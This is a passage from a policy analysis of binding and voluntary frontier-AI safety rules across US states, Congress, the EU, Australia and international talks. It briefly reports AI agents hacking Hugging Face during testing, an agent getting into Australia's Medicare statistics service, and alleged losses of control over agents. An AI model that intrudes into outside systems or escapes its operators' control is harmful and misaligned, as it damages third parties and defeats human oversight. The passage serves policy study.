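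Legislators weakened the bill late in the process. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm, and gave companies a defence for false statements made in good faith. The final law made the state's rules binding, but it also bars cities and counties from regulating frontier models, so they cannot add stricter rules of their own.

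The first dispute over SB 53 began within weeks, as Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. OpenAI had rated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex a "high" cybersecurity risk. A watchdog group, the Midas Project, said the company's framework therefore required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, but admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating, and no public enforcement action over the model is known.

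A weakness of turning promises into duties is that a company can protect itself by promising less or writing more vaguely. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said SB 53 requires companies to do little more than choose a voluntary plan and be honest about it. Still, before 2026 a company that ignored its own framework risked only criticism.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. She objected that the bill put broad duties on large models "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

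The amendments brought the Act much closer to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York adopted the same $500 million annual revenue threshold for large developers and cut its maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York's law still differs in requiring developers to report incidents within 72 hours and in letting a new office in the state's financial regulator write further rules. That office could tighten the requirements as it gains experience, without another vote in the legislature.

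The fines are small in both states. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.005% of revenue. The EU's maximum fine for breaking its rules on general-purpose models is 3% of revenue, which would be $600 million for the same developer.

### Colorado's retreat

Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that would have required developers and users of high-risk AI to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. According to Simpson's *xAI v. Bonta*, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it on 9 April 2026, and the legislature replaced it before its start date in June. The new law covers "automated decision-making technology" instead of high-risk systems and avoids mentioning discrimination. Chee reports that observers saw the replacement as a response to industry complaints and to President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws.

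The number of companies affected probably mattered. SB 53 puts its main duties on a handful of very large developers, some of which already did much of what it requires. Colorado's law would have reached any employer or bank that used AI to make important decisions, so it had far more opponents. It also had no regulator with experience running it to argue for keeping it.

### The fight over state laws

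Companies that want a uniform rule can get it from a binding federal law, or from a federal ban on state laws that puts nothing in their place. In 2025 the industry tried for the ban. The House voted for a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate Commerce Committee feared that this would break the Byrd rule, which keeps non-budget matters out of budget bills. The committee therefore made compliance with the moratorium a condition of federal broadband money, as Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* explains. The full Senate still rejected the moratorium.

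Supporters tried again that autumn through a clause in the annual defence bill. Thirty-six state attorneys general from both parties opposed it, according to *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (California Attorney General's office, 2025). In December, Trump issued an order in which he complained about "50 discordant" state standards.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, that paired federal duties for frontier developers with limits on state law. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that it could override three state laws on those developers. Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) called it the best federal framework yet proposed but judged it harmful on balance because it overrode too much state law. Seven weeks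 later the two representatives introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, it would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, while generally leaving states free to regulate how people use AI.

In September, senators were drafting a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By December, none of the three main proposals before Congress would override stronger state laws, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

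### The three federal proposals of December 2026

All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan (revised version) | Senator Adam Schiff | Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy |
| Form | Revised bill | Bill, introduced 3 December | Discussion draft |
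| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Condition for release | No binding federal safety standard, but the government can block a model | Government approval | Government safety standards, with power to block |

Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, federal penalties could be much larger than California's. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) gives a maximum of $1 million per violation per day, so a single 90-day breach could cost $90 million. In California the same breach, counted as one violation, would cost at most $1 million.

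The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. Commerce's AI testing centre could set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and require a minimum of human oversight, in effect letting it ban fully automated AI research. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Representative Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states.

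The Act's main weakness is timing. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the Act passed, but most other measures would start 18 months later. If Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would apply from July 2028. Even that is optimistic, because pending bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, and the sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Celeste Maloy is the only Republican sponsor of any of the three bills, though Democrats will control Congress from January.

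Large developers may help. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic support a comprehensive federal bill. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) welcomed the biggest companies' calls for regulation. But the current proposals would let stricter state laws survive, which removes what made a federal law attractive to companies, so their support for these bills is less certain than their support for regulation in general.

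### Two breaches with different results

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By 23 July, House members had unveiled a "kill switch" bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). The FRONTIER Act appeared the same day, but it came from a draft published in June, so the breach cannot have prompted it.

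By early December, the breach, the best-known AI incident of the year, had led to no new federal duties for developers. Two months after it, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had reached no consensus and that Trump still opposed regulation. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

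California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, counts the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 known incidents at OpenAI. Most of the others led to no known bill or rule. An incident seems to have political effects only if it harms someone outside the company, and even then the effects depend on who can act on it.

Australia's government acted faster. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced mandatory safeguards about five months after an OpenAI agent got into the Medicare statistics service and eleven months after his government had chosen voluntary guidance. The planned duties, which include risk assessments and third-party evaluation, are not yet enforceable.

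The breach was probably only one of the causes, because ministers had already turned towards a mandatory framework in July. It gave them an easily understood example in which a public service was the victim. Albanese's party also controls the lower house of parliament, whereas sponsors of a US bill need both chambers and the president's signature. Australia has no frontier developer of its own to argue that new duties would hurt a national champion.

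### Voluntary review that became approval

Trump's order of 2 June 2026 made government review of frontier models voluntary and ruled out interpreting it as a licence. Within weeks, however, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request, although it had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given the company "the green light" for a broad release. The Center for American Progress concludes that this formalised government approval for the release of frontier models.

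The change took about five weeks and needed no new law. Companies had reason to comply, since the government had just used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models. But a company cannot easily challenge an informal request in court, and neither its competitors nor the public can check whether officials treat all companies the same way. In August, five Democratic senators criticised the administration's oversight as unpredictable and its standards as opaque, according to the Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026).

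Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act as effectively a formal version of this practice. The act is the closest American example of regulators' experience leading to a binding proposal, though that experience covers only a few months and a few models. California and New York passed their laws before any state official had supervised a frontier developer.

### Safety promises in court

Four months after the Hugging Face breach, Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that it had created a public nuisance and broken California's Unfair Competition Law. Both claims rest on law much older than SB 53. Bonta accuses OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims and losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). He is seeking money and a court order to stop the risky activities. OpenAI responded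 that Bonta had singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

The deception and nuisance claims would make rules binding in different ways. To win on deception, the state has to show that OpenAI's safeguards differed from what it told the public. A ruling for the state would make such statements enforceable against any company that sells in California, perhaps including statements about the audits that six companies promised in the September 2026 accord. A company could avoid this by saying less. The nuisance claim depends on the danger to the public, so saying less would not protect a company, but a judge would have to stretch an old doctrine to cover software tests.

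Florida's attorney general had filed a similar suit in June, alleging that OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe. A coalition of 15 states has also demanded information about the Hugging Face breach, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's office (*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). State officials from both parties can sue or demand information without waiting for a legislature, which makes such efforts hard to block by lobbying. So far, these actions have produced complaints but no judgment against OpenAI over its safety promises.

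### The EU code of practice

The EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models was part of a binding law from the start. After chatbots took off, the EU "scrambled to modify its AI Act", in the words of CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, so a new kind of product prompted the change, rather than an accident involving AI. France, Germany and Italy had wanted codes of conduct instead of legal duties for these models. The final Act made the duties law, and following the code is one way for a company to show that it meets them.

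The EU published the code in July 2025. The duties began to apply that August, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later. Providers must document their models, have a policy for respecting copyright and summarise their training content. Providers of the most capable models must also assess severe risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Meta refused to sign the code but has the same duties and must show compliance in another way.

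About 13 months passed between a voluntary code and duties that the AI Office can enforce with fines. That is faster than most American efforts, mainly because legislators had set the dates in advance and did not need a second vote. A government that starts with a voluntary code could do the same by passing the later binding duties at the same time.

### Whether hardening spreads

State lawmakers in the US have copied California's AI law. Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York then rewrote its law to match, and a Massachusetts bill reproduces California's text. The federal drafts also borrowed from the state laws. California and New York count a risk as catastrophic only if the harm comes from a "single incident". The June draft in Congress left this condition out, according to the Future of Privacy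 Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The July bill, printed in the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), put it back, along with the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion.

New York's alignment also makes it less costly to comply with two state laws, as in the invented example, so it may have made the industry less interested in a federal law. A state that wrote a very different law would increase pressure for federal rules, but also for a federal override of state laws.

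The clearest element borrowed between countries is the threshold of 10^26 training operations in President Biden's 2023 order. Laws in South Korea, California and New York use it, although Trump has revoked the order. A government can thus influence others through a binding rule even after dropping it.

There is no documented case yet of a government copying another country's binding frontier-safety law as a whole. Australia's planned duties overlap with the EU's and California's, but its outside evaluation duty goes beyond California's SB 53. CSIS sees an emerging consensus on making developers adopt and publish safety frameworks. Companies had written such frameworks before any of these laws, so all three may have drawn on what companies were already doing.

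New Zealand and Japan will be useful test cases because both have tied their rules to what other countries do. Australia's new rules would let New Zealand's ministers tighten their own without breaking their promise. Japan's next review of its law could record whether Australian or European rules influenced it.

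## What the spread means for binding frontier-safety rules

Most countries with light AI rules, including New Zealand and Japan, have no frontier developer. Their choices may still make frontier AI harder to regulate, but how much harder depends on whether binding rules need those governments to take part.

### Where the developers and their chips are

Frontier developers train and run their models on very large numbers of specialised chips. The research group Epoch AI uses customs records to estimate where those chips end up. According to its *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China makes itself. The Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) reports in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that the American share reached 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the chips by number,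 but many are less powerful.

The rest of the world has little high-performance AI computing. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) put the European Union's share below 5% in 2025. They know of no major AI chip cluster operating in Australia, Italy or South Korea.

Ownership is as concentrated as location. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held an estimated 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, while Chinese companies owned just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. The companies that build frontier models often rent from these owners. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates use at the end of 2025 in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip:

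| Developer | Computing power used (H100 equivalents) |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million |
| Meta | 1.0 million |
| xAI (SpaceX) | 0.6 million |

All five are American. A chart by the writer Dror Poleg, based on Epoch's list of notable models, attributes nearly all frontier training to the United States and China.

A government can regulate a developer as its home country, where the company has its headquarters, as a host country, where its chips run, or as an importing country, where its customers are. These are often different countries. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, found that Swiss companies hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, but only one of those activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies hold one position, while Vietnam hosts four. They add that neither a company's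 nationality nor the location of its activity gives a government control by itself.

The United States is both home and host to most frontier AI, and its federal rules are permissive.

### An invented example of coverage

Suppose four countries host 60%, 25%, 10% and 5% of the world's frontier computing power. The first two adopt a binding safety rule for models trained or run on their territory, so the rule covers 85% of that power. Thirty other countries then copy one another's permissive AI guidelines. They host no frontier computing power, so coverage stays at 85%.

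Suppose companies move a fifth of the covered computing power to escape the rule. Coverage falls from 85% to 68%. If all 17 points go to the third country, its share rises to 27%. Its government can bring coverage up to 95% by adopting the same rule, so the country remains a haven only as long as its government allows it.

The two strict countries' share of the world's computing power can fall without companies moving any chips. If they hold 85 of 100 units, and the total triples to 300 while they attract only 60% of the new 200, they end up with 205 units, or about 68%. Computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI, so the tripling could take less than a year. Decisions about new data centres therefore matter more than threats to close old ones.

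The rule could also apply to companies based in the first two countries wherever their servers are. A company would then have to move its headquarters to escape the rule.

Coverage is an imperfect measure of safety, because one developer with a small share of the world's chips can still build a dangerous model. xAI builds frontier models, and it used about a tenth of the computing power of the five American developers combined. The country with 5% in the example could matter a great deal if its chips were all in one place and one company controlled them.

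### Developers moving to a regulatory haven

A regulatory haven is a jurisdiction to which firms can move an activity to escape stricter rules elsewhere. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites a warning from OpenAI that "regulatory arbitrage" will push AI development towards places with minimal oversight. The paper disputes the warning's assumption that safety oversight slows developers prohibitively, and calls the idea of an unregulated Chinese industry largely a myth.

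For havens to undermine a binding rule, four things have to be true:

- Complying with the rule costs a developer more than moving does.
- The rule applies only to activity on the government's territory, and not to the company's sales there or to its work abroad.
- The haven can supply enough chips and electricity.
- The developer's home government lets it go.

The evidence on the first condition is weak. Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model of a 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries. It includes construction, taxes, tariffs, electricity and delays, but not AI safety law. The American centre is worth about $10 billion over its lifetime. Opening a year late reduces that by about $540 million, and doubling the price of electricity reduces it by about $440 million. A centre in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), the best location, is worth about 3.5%, or $350 million, more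 than the American one.

A frontier-safety rule would seldom delay a data centre, because it applies to a model, and the chips can run other models while that one awaits approval. The wait could still be expensive for the developer, but moving the servers would not shorten it if the developer needs approval to sell the model.

Electricity limits which countries can serve as havens, because a haven has to connect a large site to power quickly. The same model estimates the time from project approval to first operation at 22 months in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. Most countries with light AI rules could not offer a frontier developer much power soon.

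The Gulf states are the most plausible havens. Transformer reports that they can build power plants quickly, have lighter permitting, and have governments with money to invest. But they are also exposed to war. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that if the conflict with Iran dragged on, the UAE would fall to sixth of the ten countries, about 7.8% behind the United States.

Gulf data centres also depend on American chips. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* describes agreements that combine Gulf money with American technology, under export rules that let approved operators buy advanced chips if they meet strict compliance conditions. Washington could add safety conditions to those approvals. A haven that wanted to avoid American chips would have few alternatives, since Epoch AI expects China's Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

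Smuggling weakens this control. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) quotes an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips reached China illegally in 2024 and 2025. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) says that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up there. Epoch AI's median estimate up to the end of 2025 is 660,000 H100 equivalents, roughly a third of China's total, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That median is slightly more than xAI used at the end of 2025, but the smuggled chips probably went to many buyers, and a developer needs them in a few large clusters to train a frontier model. American officials are considering ways to check where a chip is, which would help to enforce a safety rule as well as export controls.

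A developer can move its servers abroad without moving its staff, since researchers in San Francisco can start a training run in Abu Dhabi. But the company and its staff then stay under American law. To escape that law, the company would have to move its headquarters and persuade its researchers and investors to accept the change. Small companies sometimes do this. GIGA (2025), a German research institute, reports that Chinese AI start-ups favour Singapore as a way around American trade sanctions. A developer with over a million rented chips and close ties to its government would find it much harder to move.

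A home government can also stop a company from leaving or limit what it takes with it. Washington did not need an AI safety law to use export controls against Anthropic, and a government with that power can regulate its developers' foreign operations.

Countries that are neither home nor host to much frontier AI worry instead about driving developers away. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, says that Britain's limited market could leave it open to "regulatory flight", in which developers might stop selling there or do their research elsewhere. But it also predicts that most of AI's economic benefits will come from using it, not developing it, so a country could lose some development work and still gain most of those benefits.

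### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models weaken the argument that control of chips keeps developers from relocating. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download the model, adapt it and run it on their own computers. Training a frontier model takes a huge cluster, but running or adapting it takes far less computing power. A rule that covers 85% of frontier computing power therefore doesn't cover most of what people can do with a model whose weights are public.

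Open-weight models also make relocation less relevant. A developer in the country with 5% can publish a model that people in all the others use, without any company moving. The thirty permissive countries now matter more than they did, because a user there can remove the model's safeguards without breaking a local law.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues for keeping weights open and putting the safeguards in hardware. Chips would carry checks that let regulators monitor compliance where a model runs. The paper divides countries into a "Compute North" with chips for training, a "Compute South" with chips for running models, and a "Compute Desert" with neither, and argues that restrictions on access hurt the South and the Desert most. Older chips, which lack these checks, could still run a dangerous model.

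Nobody can recall published weights, so the period before publication matters more. Only the home country or the host country can require tests during that period, which leaves importing countries with little power over open-weight models. Open weights also make a permissive rule riskier in any country where a developer can train such a model.

### Fewer governments behind a treaty

The spread of permissive rules could also leave a future treaty without enough supporters. This assumes that the treaty needs many members, that some permissive governments would otherwise have joined, and that governments will resist binding international rules after defending light ones at home.

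Some proposals need very few members. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China as the first members of an executive council. It argues that fewer parties will make the treaty more flexible, though the plan is to add other states with significant power over AI development. Since 2022, about 82% of new AI computing power has gone to these two countries, so their agreement would cover nearly as much as in the invented example.

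Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a way to bring in other countries. Governments would set up similar rules for frontier developers, an international agency would check them, and only countries that passed could import the most advanced chips. Belfield thinks this could work because many steps in making AI chips depend on only one to three companies, whereas each item under nuclear export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

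A permissive government would then have to choose between keeping its light rules and getting advanced chips. The European Union made a similar offer when it allowed freer data transfers to countries with strict privacy laws. But the plan requires the United States, which controls much of the chip supply, to have a binding rule of its own first.

Belfield also describes four kinds of duty that a binding regime could build up over time:

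1. Developers tell the government about a large training run in advance, and later need its approval.
2. They protect the model's weights from theft to a set standard.
3. Data centres report how companies use their chips, and inspectors check the reports.
4. Independent testers examine a model before release, and the regulator can refuse permission.

A home or host country can impose all four, but an importing country can realistically impose only the last, by refusing to let the model onto its market. This supports the view that a few host countries are enough, though importing countries still have a role.

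They could have considerable influence if they acted together. In the model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, a 5% rise in a data centre's revenue raises its lifetime value by about 8.5%. If a fall in revenue lowers that value at the same rate, losing customers who provide about 2% of revenue would cancel the UAE's advantage over the United States as a location. In the invented example, the thirty permissive countries have no frontier chips, but if each buys 1% of the developers' services, together they make up 30% of the market.

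A small country acting alone would lose more than the developer. The company could leave a market worth 1% of its sales, while the country would lose access to the newest models, as Britain's business secretary feared in December 2026. The spread of permissive rules takes away the partners with whom a small country could act. CERRE recommends that the EU build an alternative with middle powers such as Britain, Canada and Japan, which mostly buy their frontier AI from abroad.

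Governments that wait for one another can also get stuck without binding rules. Suppose thirty governments would each adopt a binding rule once ten others had done so. If none has one, none will adopt one. If ten adopt it for their own reasons, the other twenty will follow, so the same governments with the same preferences can end up all permissive or all strict. Britain, for example, chose to seek agreement among the G20 countries before passing its own AI bill, while the United States was urging the same group to regulate lightly.

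A few countries have influence without hosting much computing power or buying many services. Almost all advanced AI chips come from a single foundry in Taiwan, according to Stanford HAI. Taiwan's AI law has no fines for companies, but the government's export decisions could matter more to a treaty than any domestic AI rule. Counting the countries with light rules would not capture this kind of influence.

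### Trade terms that restrict later laws

Trade agreements could make permissive rules harder to reverse. The source-code clauses and the ban on digital discrimination in the American tariff deals might have this effect. These terms would obstruct a frontier-safety rule only if they were in force and covered that rule, the partner country wanted to pass it, and the United States chose to object.

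Since the terms mainly protect American companies abroad, they do little to hinder the United States from regulating its own developers. But they restrict importing countries such as Malaysia, which makes those countries less likely to jointly use access to their markets to put pressure on developers.

A future American government could decide not to object to such laws. It could also ask partners to adopt safety tests in return for chips, as Belfield proposes. The effect of these agreements therefore depends mostly on what the American government wants at the time. Partners might reasonably worry that they will still be committed to light rules after the reasons for them are gone.

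### Testing capacity and premature rules

Defenders of light rules say that such rules prepare governments for binding ones. Regulators cannot enforce a safety standard unless they know how to test a frontier model, and voluntary cooperation gives them practice. *From Turing to Tomorrow* calls Britain's AI Security Institute an "excellent foundation" for a binding regime. Belfield lists the EU and ten countries, including Singapore, Japan and South Korea, as members of an international network of such bodies. Several of these governments have light rules at home.

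There is some evidence that voluntary testing can lead to binding rules. Early American practice in reviewing models led to a bill that would make approval compulsory. But when testing is voluntary, a developer can refuse it or show the testers only what it chooses. A government can also change the testing institute's purpose, as the United States proposed in its 2025 memorandums with Japan and South Korea.

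*From Turing to Tomorrow* also reports a dispute over whether the British institute should become the regulator. Some think its expertise makes it the obvious choice. Others worry that companies would stop working openly with an organisation that could punish them. A separate regulator would avoid this problem but would need to recruit people with the same scarce skills.

The other defence of light rules is that binding rules passed too early can lock in the wrong duties. Many frontier laws apply above a threshold of training computation, such as 10^26 operations. Suppose better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year. After two years, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations by using one-ninth as many, or about 1.1 × 10^25, and the law would not apply to the new model.

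The size of a training run also leaves out much of what developers do with their chips. OpenAI used about half its computing power in 2025 to run models for customers, and Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. Belfield acknowledges that the argument for regulating through chips would be much weaker if progress stopped depending on scale, or if developers learned to spread training across many sites.

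Duties can also apply at the wrong moment. A rule that requires tests before release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents carried it out during a test.

Legislators can reduce these risks without waiting. *From Turing to Tomorrow* suggests applying the rules to any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used for the largest model. If the largest run used 5 × 10^27 operations, the threshold would be 5 × 10^26, and it would rise as models grew. This keeps the number of regulated developers small, though it would exempt older models while they were still dangerous. An office with the power to write further rules, as in New York, can correct a duty that turns out badly. The risk of locking in the wrong duties is a good reason to write adaptable laws, but it does not justify having no laws, especially since voluntary frameworks can also focus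 on the wrong dangers.

### What the summits and treaties require

Governments have held frequent international meetings on AI since 2023, when Britain hosted the first AI safety summit. None of these meetings has produced a binding duty on frontier developers.

The 2025 summit in Paris is the best-known failure. GIGA reports that 62 countries signed its statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, while the United States and Britain declined. It says their refusal severely undermined global governance because the two countries account for roughly 40% of global AI funding. But little frontier regulation was lost, since the statement would not have obliged signatories to test or restrict a model. Britain said it declined partly because the text did not deal adequately with national security, which shows that a country can also refuse such a statement because it finds it too weak.

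The next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, had wider support. More than 80 countries signed its declaration, including the United States and China. The declaration lists voluntary initiatives and has no binding commitments. The United States had not moved towards regulation in the year between the two summits, so the number of signatures is a poor measure of support for binding rules.

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, becomes legally binding on states that ratify it. They must make sure that public authorities use AI consistently with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For private companies, a state can either apply the convention's duties directly or address the risks in another way. The convention excludes national defence and, in most cases, research on unreleased systems. It has no fines, and members supervise one another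 through reports and meetings. The United States, Britain and the EU have signed, but a signature alone does not oblige a government to carry it out. Even a government that ratifies the convention would not have to require safety tests of a frontier model in training.

The United Nations has set up a scientific panel that reports on AI's risks and opportunities, and a Global Dialogue where governments discuss them. The Dialogue's first session, in Geneva in July 2026, was open to all 193 member states and had the panel's first report to work from, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). A few weeks earlier, leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, had invited frontier AI executives to their summit at Évian in France. Neither UN process can require governments to act on the panel's findings.

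| Process | Participants | What it binds anyone to do |
|---|---|---|
| Paris statement, 2025 | 62 countries, without the US and Britain | Nothing |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the US and China | Nothing |
| Council of Europe convention | Signatories include the EU, the US and Britain | States that ratify must protect human rights in public use of AI and report on it |
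| UN panel and Global Dialogue | All 193 member states | Nothing beyond the panel's duty to report |
| US–China talks, 2026 | Two governments | No published legal duty |

These processes show that governments agree easily to texts that require nothing of them. Because none of the processes proposed binding frontier duties, they leave open whether permissive governments would have blocked such duties.

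### The talks between the United States and China

The US-China talks matter more for coverage than any summit because they involve the two governments with the most frontier computing power. The first meeting, in Geneva in May 2024, went badly. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls it a mismatch, because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China saw the talks mainly as a way to stabilise relations, while the Americans saw them as a specialised channel for managing risk.

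China announced a new dialogue after President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, but the leaders signed nothing on AI there (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). When President Xi Jinping visited the White House in September, he urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times, 2026, *‘Under human control’*).

The September meeting produced an agreement to hold regular talks and set up a channel for AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). In the statements printed in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House uses the term "super intelligence" and China uses "AI", but both sides promise to exchange views on risks and benefits, and neither promises to limit anything. In mid-November, public statements still did not explain who would staff the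 channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Afterwards he told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). According to Voice of America, no written statement released after the talks includes the agreement.

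The incident channel could still be useful. A government that learns quickly of an escaped agent or a stolen model can protect its own networks, and regular meetings may build the trust that a later agreement would need. But a warning comes after something has gone wrong, and the two governments have no rule for which incidents to report.

Permissive rules in the United States affect these talks directly. American opponents of regulation often argue that China would not follow the same rules. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told ThePrint that Chinese officials have asked whether the United States regulates its own most advanced models enough. Each government can use the other's light or unclear rules as a reason for caution about binding ones.

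To promise China that American developers will test every frontier model before release, the president would need the power to require it. His voluntary review scheme does not give him that power, but the federal bills of December 2026 would. Whether Congress passes one of those bills probably matters more for a binding agreement than how many other countries have adopted light rules.
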